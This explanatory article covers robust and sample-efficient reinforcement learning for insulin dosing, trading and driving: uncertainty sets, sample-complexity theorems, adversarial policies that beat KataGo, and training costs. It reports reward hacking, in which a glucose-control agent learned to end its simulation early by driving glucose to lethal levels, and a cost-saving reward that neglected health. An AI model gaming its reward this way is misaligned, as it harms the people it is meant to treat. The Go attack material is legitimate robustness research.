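# Robust and sample-efficient reinforcement learning in healthcare, finance and driving: safety checks, ethical review and dual use

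## How reinforcement learning reaches high-stakes decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical score it receives after each one. More familiar kinds of machine learning make predictions. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as that between asking what will happen to a patient and asking what should be done.

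Reinforcement learning first succeeded in games and robotics, and researchers now propose it for medicine, financial trading and driving, where a bad choice can injure or ruin people. Much of the current research aims to make programs either more robust, so that they keep working when conditions differ from those they learned in, or more sample-efficient, so that they need less experience to learn. Either improvement makes a system cheaper to build or easier to defend before a hospital board, a bank or a regulator, and so affects how many systems will need checking.

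### An insulin dose as a decision problem

A doctor treating a hospital patient with type 2 diabetes may have to choose an insulin dose every morning. Too small a dose leaves blood glucose high, which harms the body over months and years, while too large a dose can lower it enough to kill within hours. Some of today's insulin may still be active tomorrow, so the doctor has to choose each dose with the next ones in mind.

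The *state* is what the doctor knows this morning: recent glucose readings, body weight, kidney function and the doses already given. The *action* is the dose, in units of insulin. The *reward* is a number calculated from later glucose readings, high when they are in the healthy range and low otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. "Two units more if the morning reading is above 180" is a policy, and so is a neural network with millions of parameters. Two patients in the same recorded state can respond differently to the same dose, so the description must also include *transition probabilities*, the chance of each possible state tomorrow given today's state and dose.

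That leaves the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count: a reward that arrives *t* days from now counts γ^*t* times its face value. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The value of a policy π, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a starting state *s*:

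$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{average of } \left( r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \right)$$

Here *r*₀ is today's reward, *r*₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The average is over everything that might happen to a patient who starts in state *s* and whose doses follow the policy π. The goal is to find a policy whose value is as high as possible.

In an invented example of how the discount factor γ works, a large dose earns a reward of 1 today but causes a low reading, and a reward of −1, tomorrow. A moderate dose earns 0.5 today and 0.8 tomorrow. With γ = 0, only today's reward counts, so the large dose is better. With γ = 0.9, the large dose is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the moderate dose is worth 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22, so the moderate dose is better. As a rule of thumb, the planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten days when γ = 0.9.

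"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Last night's insulin still affects a patient's glucose this morning, so this assumption fails unless the state includes last night's dose. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that counting the entire history as the state always makes the assumption hold, though such a state may be too large to use. A doctor also sees only measurements of the body, not its full condition, which makes the problem a *partially observable* MDP.

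*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a real version of this example, built with hospitals in Shanghai. The system divides the day into seven points around meals and bedtime, and plans one day ahead. The action is an insulin dose between 1 and 40 units. The reward ranges from −1 to 1 and is −1 whenever glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). The discount factor is 0.9, which at seven steps a day gives an effective horizon of about a day and a half. People made all of these choices, and the learning algorithm does not change them.

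### Where the experience comes from

Nobody knows the transition probabilities for a patient, so the program can't use standard planning methods to compute the best policy directly. It has to learn from experience, which can come from live trial and error, a simulator or past records.

In *online* learning, the program picks a dose, observes the result and adjusts. It can find out whether an unusual dose works better only by giving one. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, consider this impractical in clinical medicine because it would expose patients to risks that no one could justify outside a formal trial. Some areas of healthcare do allow it. Gazi and colleagues describe phone apps that learn online when to send a person a health prompt. A badly timed prompt is mostly a nuisance, although a user who gets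 too many may delete the app, which also stops the learning.

In a simulator, a program can try any dose in any state as often as its developers like, without involving a real patient. Training this way can work well. In the racing game Gran Turismo, a policy that learned entirely in the simulator beat champion human players without further learning during the races. Gazi and colleagues attribute such successes to long interaction with the target environment, or a faithful copy of it, and to the environment changing little afterwards.

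Insulin research has an unusually good simulator, UVA/Padova, which models people with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of animal studies before human trials. For one experiment, Frost and colleagues used it to generate 10 million ten-minute steps, equal to about 190 years of a single patient's life. Some insulin studies go no further than simulation. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), for example, reports tests only on virtual adults, citing the danger of insulin dosing. A simulator can't reproduce anything its makers left out, and the resulting difference between simulation and reality is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

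*Offline* reinforcement learning works from records of what doctors did and what happened next. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled 376,310 insulin decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients for this purpose. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents a policy learned from the records of 5,228 heart-surgery patients. Patients face no extra risk while the program learns, but the records contain only the doses that doctors chose. If no doctor ever gave 30 units to a certain kind of patient, the data hold no direct evidence of what that dose would do. Off-policy evaluation, the usual way to estimate how a new policy would perform, also relies on such records.

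Reinforcement learning in healthcare relies heavily on existing records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on historical data, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

A system can also learn from both patient records and simulation. Wang and colleagues used the records of 12,981 inpatients to train a model of how patients respond to insulin. They then trained the policy using that model as a simulator, with a second training signal that kept its doses close to what clinicians had prescribed, before trying it on 16 patients. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, randomised trial with 149 patients, partly at the same hospital, but it should not be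 added to this evidence because it tested a different system. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, had developed that system with XGBoost, a method that learns to predict from examples.

Driving and trading use the same sources in different proportions. A car company can't let an untrained policy learn to handle red lights by trial and error on real roads, so it first trains the policy in simulators and on logs of human driving, then tests it on the road with a safety driver. The physics of a car is fairly easy to simulate, but other people's driving is much harder.

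A trading firm can let a policy learn from small live orders, where a mistake costs money, at first mostly the firm's own. The policy can also learn from long price histories, but these don't show how its own orders would have affected prices. Because a large order moves the price, a replay of past data can make a policy look better than it is. A market simulator can include this effect, but only by relying on assumptions about how other traders would respond. Traders also tend to change their behaviour once a strategy becomes common.

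### Robust, efficient and safe

Someone who reads that a new method is "robust" or "efficient" may well suppose that it is also safer. The words describe different things.

Sample efficiency describes how little experience an algorithm needs. Chi and colleagues count the samples an algorithm needs before the value of its learned policy is within a small margin ε of the best possible value from every starting state. An insulin algorithm that reaches this point with the records of 1,000 patients is more efficient than one that needs 10,000. "Value" here means the reward as the designers wrote it.

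Robustness is how well a policy keeps working when conditions change, such as with new patients, in another hospital or with different meals. Robust MDPs build this in by optimising the policy for the worst case in a chosen set of possible environments. Safety is whether harm stays within limits that people have agreed to accept, for instance that a patient should spend almost no time with dangerously low glucose. Those limits come from outside the learning problem, and the reward may not reflect them.

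*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) shows how a reward can encourage a lethal policy. The reward was a risk score that was always negative, so the program lost points at every step of the simulation. It could lose the fewest points by driving the virtual patient's glucose to an extreme level, which ended the simulation early. The designers therefore added a penalty of 100,000 points for reaching such a level. Without that penalty, a more sample-efficient algorithm would have learned the lethal policy sooner.

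A badly designed reward can be hard to spot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an insulin task whose reward favours low spending on insulin and hospital visits. The policy that scores highest saves money but does not minimise the patient's health risk. If that policy were made robust, it would put savings ahead of health for a wider range of patients.

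In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) also used virtual patients to distinguish robustness from safety. They took eight learning methods designed to respect safety limits and trained each on a single patient per age group and type of diabetes. Then they tested the policies on nine unseen patients for each type. The targets were to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and to score below 5 on a risk index that weighs low glucose more heavily than high.

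Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the patients they had trained on, keeping glucose in range 83 to 89% of the time. On new patients, all seven missed both targets, with glucose in range 74 to 78% of the time. By the study's own standard, these policies were safe for the patients they had trained on but, on average, unsafe for others. The eighth method, PCPO, kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on training patients and 39% on new ones, which made it the most robust of the eight but also the most dangerous. Training on one patient per group is a harsh test, and training on hundreds would probably have narrowed the gap for the other seven methods. But a narrower gap would not show whether a policy like PCPO's is fit to use.

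A policy can also be safe without being sample-efficient. One that takes 190 simulated years to learn may still be safe, because slow learning in a simulator uses computing time but harms no one.

Some evaluators already treat robustness and safety as separate properties. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives developers a checklist with seven questions on robustness, six on generalisation, ten on safety and four on transparency.

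### Reviewing the research and reviewing the system

An insulin-dosing policy developed in research goes through two kinds of review before and during its use on patients. The first covers the research. Before a study starts, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) asks whether it treats its participants properly, and before the study is published, peer reviewers ask whether the work is sound. The second covers the system. A regulator or hospital assesses whether the product is safe enough for the specific ward where it will be used, and someone monitors it during use.

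Wang and colleagues used past patient records and a trial to study a program that recommends insulin treatment. Ethics bodies at three hospitals approved the use of the records and waived the requirement for patient consent. Each trial participant gave written consent, and a physician confirmed the insulin regimen twice a day and could reject the program's advice. The physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

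Research without participants gets much lighter ethical review. Frost and colleagues state that their simulator study needed no ethical approval, and Frost and Harris state that their dataset of de-identified records needed no approval beyond what already existed. This is normal, because ethics committees exist to protect the people in a study, and the future patients of a later product are not in it. Kwon and colleagues include a short impact statement that warns against relying too much on the kind of safety layer they test. Their code is public, so anyone can download it without reading the warning.

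Building a policy is already much faster than checking one. Frost and Harris needed 12 minutes on a laptop to turn a hospital database into a training set, and between 80 minutes and three and a half hours on one desktop graphics card to train with each of their algorithms, not counting the years the hospital spent collecting the records. The 16-patient trial in Shanghai ran from late June to early October 2022, and Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary. A more efficient algorithm needs fewer records, but a doctor still has to watch each patient for five days. A developer may cite a robustness result as a reason to watch fewer patients, whether or not the result supports that. The dual-use concern is that people with harmful aims can benefit from the same savings. The central question in healthcare, finance and driving is whether checking keeps up as research makes policies faster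 to train and easier to trust.

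## What a robustness guarantee proves

Most theorems about robust reinforcement learning guarantee that a learned policy's worst-case performance across a specified set of environments, called the *uncertainty set*, is close to the best any policy could achieve. The guarantee applies only to environments in that set. A hospital that buys a "provably robust" insulin policy therefore needs to know whether its patients fall inside the set, which the theorem doesn't establish.

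### The worst case inside a set

Researchers start from a *nominal* model, meaning the transition probabilities they have estimated from data or built into a simulator. In an ordinary MDP, the value of an action is today's reward plus the discounted average value of tomorrow's state. The best policy satisfies this relation, the *Bellman equation*, for every state *s* and action *a*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^0(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

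Here *P*⁰ is the nominal model, *s′* is a possible next state, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the value of taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A *robust MDP* has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor, but it replaces the single model with a set *U*(*s*,*a*) of probability distributions around the nominal one. The average becomes the lowest average that any distribution in the set gives:

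$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s')$$

Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an opponent called "nature", which picks the transition probabilities that hurt the policy most. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) solve the equation by starting with every value at zero, calculating the right-hand side and repeatedly putting the result back in. Each round multiplies the remaining error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, fifty rounds remove more than 99% of the initial error.

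Writing the set as *U*(*s*,*a*) assumes that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, a property called *(s,a)-rectangularity*. This makes the problem solvable, because a computer can work through one small minimisation at a time. It also allows combinations of worst cases that can't occur together. For example, a high insulin dose is worst for a patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin, and a low dose is worst for one who is unusually resistant. Under a rectangular set, the same patient on the same morning can be treated as sensitive when the high dose is evaluated and resistant when the low dose is evaluated.

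A more general version, *s-rectangularity*, sets one limit on the total model error across all the actions in a state. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) explain in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy may then have to choose among actions at random, which would be hard to justify when treating patients.

### Two actions and a shift of 0.1

An invented example with a single decision shows how the worst case can change a choice. Action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −40 otherwise, an average of 7.5. Action B gives 6 with probability 0.95 and 2 otherwise, an average of 5.8. An ordinary learner picks A because its average is higher.

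Suppose the uncertainty set allows up to 0.1 of probability to move from each action's good outcome to its bad one. In the worst case, A's average reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, and B's is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 2 = 5.4. The robust choice is B, which is guaranteed an average reward of at least 5.4 in every environment in the set. If the nominal model is correct, choosing B instead of A lowers the average reward by 1.7 per decision.

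The choice between A and B depends on the size of the uncertainty set. A's worst-case value falls by 0.5 for every 0.01 of probability shifted, and B's falls by only 0.04, so the two are equal at a shift of about 0.037. A designer who allows a shift of up to 0.03 gets A, and one who allows up to 0.04 gets B.

Suppose B can also fail in a way nobody has recorded, paying −100 with probability 0.1, and that its chance of paying 6 falls by the same amount. Its true average is then 0.85 × 6 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.8. This change moves no more probability than the designer allowed for, yet the result is far below the guaranteed 5.4 and also below A's worst case of 2.5. The theorem is still correct, because the set never included an environment with that failure. Rechecking the calculation would not reveal the problem, because −100 doesn't appear in it.

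Even inside the uncertainty set, the guarantee applies only to an average. With B, up to 15% of decisions may end in the bad outcome without violating the guarantee. A designer who wants a firm limit on how often glucose falls too low also needs a constraint or a shield.

### Measuring the size of a shift

Three measures of distance from the nominal model appear most often in this research:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left|P(s') - P^0(s')\right| \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s'} \frac{\left(P(s') - P^0(s')\right)^2}{P^0(s')} \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_{s'} P(s') \log \frac{P(s')}{P^0(s')}$$

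*Total variation* (TV) is the amount of probability shifted from some outcomes to others. *Chi-squared* and *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) divergence also depend on the outcomes' original probabilities. The table gives all three for a two-outcome model in which the probability of the bad outcome rises by 0.1.

| Probability of the bad outcome | TV | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
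| From 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| From 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 | infinite | infinite |

The last row matters most for safety. A KL or chi-squared set, however large, can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model considers possible. Lu and colleagues point out that TV sets don't have this restriction, and neither do sets based on *Wasserstein distance*, which also depends on how far apart the states are. If an insulin model is fitted to records in which no patient on a certain dose had a seizure, it gives seizures zero probability at that dose, and so does every model in a KL set around it.

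A TV set can add a new outcome to an action, but only if the designers have listed that outcome as a state and given it a value. If all four payoffs in the two-action example are states that either action might lead to, 0.1 of B's probability can now shift to −40, which lowers B's worst case to 1.2. A's worst case is still 2.5, so the robust choice is A again. The only change is in which states each action might lead to, since the data and the permitted shift of 0.1 are the same as before.

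### What robustness costs in data

Shi and colleagues studied mathematically whether learning a robust policy takes more data than learning an ordinary one. They assumed that the learner can draw as many samples as it likes from a simulator of the nominal model, for every state and action. They then counted the samples it needs to come within ε of the best robust value with high probability. The results below are for *S* states, *A* actions and an uncertainty set of size σ, and leave out constants and logarithms.

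| Uncertainty set | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | *SA* / ((1−γ)³ε²) |
| TV | *SA* / ((1−γ)² max(1−γ, σ) ε²) |
| Chi-squared | at most *SA*(1+σ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |

For total variation (TV) uncertainty sets, learning a robust policy never takes more samples than ordinary learning. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, it takes about a twentieth as many. Shi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm could do much better. For chi-squared sets with σ near 1, they proved that every algorithm needs about 1/(1−γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many when γ = 0.99.

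Learning with TV sets takes fewer samples because the differences in value between states are smaller, and smaller differences take fewer samples to estimate. At every step, nature can send the system to the worst state with probability σ, so a good starting position is soon lost. In the example with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the gap in value between the best and the worst state is at most about 5, where in an ordinary problem it could be as much as 100. Needing fewer samples doesn't mean the resulting policy is better, because the learner is solving a different problem, in which ε measures the distance from the best *robust* value, and that value falls as σ grows.

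With a chi-squared set, the worst-case average is roughly the ordinary average minus √σ times the standard deviation. A rare, very bad outcome can account for most of the standard deviation, and estimating its probability takes many samples.

Chi and colleagues listed tight bounds for other kinds of set as an open question in 2025. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) has since answered much of it for KL. Its bounds depend on *p*, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model. If the size of the set, δ, is below both *p* and (1−γ)², learning a robust policy takes no more samples than learning an ordinary one, up to constant and logarithmic factors. From δ = 1 upwards, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as e^δ, until δ reaches log(1/*p*). The set then includes a model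 that puts all the probability on the worst outcome possible under the nominal model. In the two-action example *p* is 0.05, so this happens at a δ of about 3, where A is worth −40 and B is worth 2. The learner then needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is, and about *SA*/*p* samples are enough whatever the value of ε.

### Guarantees for long-run averages

All of these results use a discount factor. For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a warehouse or a power grid, the average reward per step is often a more natural target, but it is harder to analyse. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gives the first finite-sample guarantee for robust average-reward learning, covering KL sets and a family that includes chi-squared.

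The theorem has two conditions. First, under every policy, the nominal system's state must eventually stop depending on where it started. This fits a hospital stay badly, because the stay ends in either discharge or death. Second, the uncertainty set must be small. If the set is defined by KL divergence, its size can be at most *p*/8, where *p* is the probability of the rarest transition, and less if the influence of the starting state fades slowly. If *p* is 1%, even the largest set allowed lets that transition's probability rise only to about 1.5%. Someone who reads that a policy is robust would probably expect it to cope with a larger change.

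Lu and colleagues weakened the first condition in 2026. Their guarantee covers both kinds of rectangularity and all the distances described above. KL sets still have to be small, but TV and Wasserstein sets can be any positive size. The weaker condition introduces a factor of 1/*p*² in the number of samples needed, where *p* is the probability of the rarest transition. If *p* is 1%, that factor is 10,000.

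Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, found matching upper and lower bounds for TV uncertainty sets and showed when a robust method is unnecessary. They use a quantity *H*₀, which measures how much more total reward the best starting state brings than the worst one under the nominal model. A suitable ordinary policy loses at most σ*H*₀ in average reward when it moves from the nominal model to the worst environment in the set. With rewards between 0 and 1, *H*₀ = 5 and σ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05 per step, and a user who can accept that loss does not need a robust method. At σ = 0.1 the bound is 0.5, half of the largest possible reward, which is too weak to be very reassuring.

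Yang and colleagues find that robustness can require extra samples even with TV sets when the acceptable loss is smaller than σ*H*₀. This result is compatible with that of Shi and colleagues because the two papers define their sets differently. Shi and colleagues give every state and action the same σ. Yang and colleagues allow any amount up to σ, including none, so nature can no longer shift every state towards the worst one. A claim that robustness needs almost no extra samples may therefore depend on a detail of the set that few users would think to check.

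### Who chooses the set

In these theorems the size of the uncertainty set, σ or δ, is an input. Shi and colleagues remark that researchers often pick the set by hand, as a small ball around the nominal model. More samples reduce ε, the error in solving the stated problem, but they can't determine the set's size, because they all come from the nominal environment and don't show how different the next one will be. A developer with unlimited records from one hospital would still have to guess σ for a hospital in another country.

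A developer could measure how much transition probabilities vary among, say, ten hospitals and choose an uncertainty set that covers the variation. Kwon and colleagues' virtual patients could serve the same purpose, since the policies in their experiment failed because of differences between patients. But a set chosen this way covers only the kinds of differences already observed. A new drug that changes how patients respond to insulin might produce transition probabilities well outside it.

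Developers also have an incentive to choose a small uncertainty set, because a smaller set gives a higher guaranteed value. In the two-action example, the developer would recommend A with a guarantee of 6.0 if the permitted shift is 0.03, but B with a guarantee of 5.4 if it is 0.1. A reviewer would learn more from the recommended action and its guaranteed value over a range of σ than from any single figure.

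An uncertainty set can also be too large. Almost any useful dose of insulin carries a small risk of severely low glucose. A large KL set can include models in which that outcome is certain, and the robust policy may then give hardly any insulin and leave glucose high for weeks. Rectangularity also pushes the policy toward caution, because it adds worst cases that no real patient could present. A review that looks only for dangerous actions can easily miss this over-caution, because each dose looks prudent on its own.

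The uncertainty sets in this research cover transitions but not the reward. Shi and colleagues say that uncertainty about the reward would be easy to add, but they mean uncertainty about its numerical value, and accounting for that doesn't help when the designers have rewarded the wrong thing.

### From tables to neural networks

The theorems above are about *tabular* problems, in which the algorithm keeps a separate entry for each combination of state and action. An insulin system that records ten measurements at ten levels each and chooses among 40 doses would need a table with 400 billion entries. Frost and Harris's dataset has about one insulin decision for every million of them.

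The theorems also assume that the learner can try every action in every state, as in a simulator. Shi and colleagues extend their results to existing records by replacing *SA* in the bounds with 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data that covers the rarest state-action pair. If doctors never gave a certain dose in a certain state, μ is zero and the bound is infinite.

When the table would be too large, developers use neural networks, which estimate values for states they have never seen from states that look similar. The tabular proofs don't apply to these networks. Some simpler forms of estimation do have theorems, such as computing values as a weighted sum of known features. Steier (2025) warns in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying these theorems to the features inside a neural network breaks their assumptions and can give misleading confidence. Another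 common assumption, that the chosen family of functions can represent the result of every Bellman update, can rarely be checked in practice.

Steier proposes a partial test of whether the features are adequate. The developer fits value functions to data from randomly chosen actions, then checks whether the errors on fresh data grow as the planning horizon lengthens. If they do, the features are inadequate. The test is practical in a simulator, but on a hospital ward it would require giving patients random doses.

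When a developer describes a neural-network policy as robust, the evidence is normally a set of experiments in altered environments. These experiments can be very informative, but they cover only the alterations that someone tried. A policy is "provably" robust only if a theorem holds for every environment in a defined set.

### False readings and deliberate opponents

Two other problems are also called robustness problems, and the guarantees above cover neither. In the first, the world behaves as the model predicts, but the policy receives wrong information about its state. A glucose sensor may read 40 mg/dL too high, or someone may put a sticker on a road sign to fool a car's camera. The policy then picks a good action for a state the patient or the car isn't in. A robust MDP assumes the policy sees the true state, so making the transition probabilities worse doesn't represent this error.

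The second problem is an opponent who studies the policy and looks for its weaknesses. Because the opponent is part of the environment, a new strategy changes the transition probabilities, and it can move them far outside any small ball around their past values. This matters a great deal in markets, where other traders profit from predictable mistakes, but little for insulin dosing, where nobody is trying to defeat the policy.

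The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won over 97% of games against it, even when it searched far enough ahead to be superhuman, but they were poor Go players and lost to human amateurs. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it themselves.

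The main weakness involved *cyclic groups*, stones that form a closed loop. KataGo misjudged whether such a group was in danger and let the opponent capture it. Human players learn to handle these shapes easily, so it seemed that more training should fix the weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of games. An opponent using an unrelated trick won 91%. In this trick, the program needlessly gives away two stones, which lets the opponent revive a group of its own stones that was effectively captured.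 KataGo's developers later added examples of the newer attacks to the training, but another cyclic opponent still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used a very deep search.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games when the defender searched to a moderate depth. Deeper search helped the defender against this attacker, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the defender searched very deeply.

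The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case the old design was the cause. The new program played at a professional level, but cyclic attacks still beat it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never encounter the positions it handles badly. Some developers also train driving policies by self-play.

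Go should have been easy to defend because the rules are fixed, an opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and the program was already far better than any human. The attackers could query the program for its move in any position, an advantage that attackers elsewhere may lack. A trading firm's rivals, for example, usually have to infer how it would act from its orders. Even so, the defender from the nine rounds would have passed any test built from the attacks known at the time, and it lost four out of five games to the next attack.

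## Cheaper training and the unchanged cost of testing

A developer has to cover seven costs before deploying a learned policy in healthcare, finance or driving. Research on efficient learning has cut some of them by factors of hundreds and left others unchanged.

| Cost | What the developer has to provide | Effect of more efficient learning |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Recorded or simulated decisions to learn from | Falls directly |
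| Computing | Processor time for training | Usually falls, though some methods do more calculation on each sample |
| Human demonstrations | Recordings of people doing the task well | Can fall a great deal |
| Expertise | People who can design rewards and simulators and find faults | Falls a little, mainly through published code |
| Validation | Evidence that the finished policy is safe enough | Unchanged |
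| Permission | Approval from a regulator, hospital or exchange | Unchanged |
| Liability | Money to compensate people the policy harms | Unchanged |

### Ways of learning from less

Algorithms can learn from less experience by using it more than once. Many driving policies learn with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which updates the policy from its latest batch of experience and then discards the batch. Other algorithms store old experience and reuse it. *SEAR* (Nagy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) does this to train a robot's policy that chooses several actions at a time. From a stored sequence of ten actions, for example, it learns the value of the first action, of the first two together, and so on up to all ten. Most earlier methods of this kind learned only the value of the whole sequence. On the 20 hardest of the 50 simulated manipulation tasks in the Metaworld benchmark,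 SEAR's success rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

A hospital can train a program on old records alone, but using the records more efficiently doesn't supply what is missing from them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of a program that learns to price aeroplane tickets from past sales. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so the program may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. The season is a *hidden confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome but doesn't appear in the data. One remedy is to find something that affects sales only by changing prices, such as the cost of fuel, and to learn only from the price changes it causes. Hospital records can have the same problem, because doctors may give different insulin doses to patients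 who look unwell in ways that nobody writes down. It is much harder to think of something that affects a patient's health only by changing the insulin dose.

Developers can also fit a *world model*, a simulator learned from data, and train the policy in it, as Wang and colleagues did for their insulin system in Shanghai. The policy can then try doses that no doctor chose, so it learns much more from each record. However, the model's predictions for those doses are guesses, and training for high reward tends to push the policy towards choices whose reward the model overestimates.

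A policy can learn from far fewer demonstrations if it gets most of its experience elsewhere. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to copy 30 minutes of human driving (200 nine-second clips). The copy drives poorly by itself. They then trained a second policy by self-play, in which every car in the simulator follows the same policy, and penalized it when its choices drifted too far from the copy's. The penalty is the KL divergence, which also measures the size of some uncertainty sets. Self-play alone tends to produce driving that works among identical cars but that people would not expect. Adding the penalty reduced the rate of at-fault collisions in replayed traffic from 2.1% to 0.6%. The imitation method they compared it with used 52 days of human driving, about 2,500 times as much.

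The 30 minutes cover only the driving that the first network copied. The simulator's roads, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded traffic scenes, or about 125 hours. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recorded those scenes with its own cars and published them, so the researchers got them free.

*Pretraining* means learning general skills from a large body of other data, so that a new task needs only a little practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which pretrained language models each control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes and then faces ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, including every episode with a toy piano and an abacus. No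 model got all the laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 episodes the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. Performance also depends a good deal on how a model connects to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller.

Language models give developers a second route to cheap control because someone else has already paid for the pretraining, though much of the cost moves from training the system to running it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model succeeds in one attempt in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot policies, projects that the cost per completed task will fall to about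 $12 within a year if the pace since September holds. That price might suit a warehouse, but a car has to react within a fraction of a second, so a small, specially trained policy still makes more sense for driving.

### Cheap experience and efficient learning

A developer who can't train a policy on less experience may still be able to make that experience cheaper. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator that represents cars as moving boxes and doesn't simulate cameras. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, more than three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered on real roads by September 2026. At commercial cloud rates, a million simulated kilometres cost less than $5, so the experience for the whole run cost less than $8,000 (1,600 × $5), excluding salaries and failed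 attempts.

Gigaflow's training run was very sample-inefficient, amounting to 9,500 years of driving. It succeeded because Gigaflow made each year almost free to simulate.

Cornelisse and colleagues used far less simulated driving and much cheaper hardware. A third team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with two types of network in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026).

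| | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Sisask and colleagues | Cornelisse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 57 and 630 years | about 63 years |
| Human driving copied | none | none | 30 minutes |
| Hardware | eight data-centre GPUs | one data-centre GPU per network | one consumer GPU |
| Training time | under 10 days | 8 to 10 days per network | 15 hours |

The 63 years come from 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each. This is about 1/150 of Gigaflow's total, but still thousands of times more practice than a person gets before a driving test. The table compares how much training each method used, but it doesn't show which method is better, because the teams used different maps and tests.

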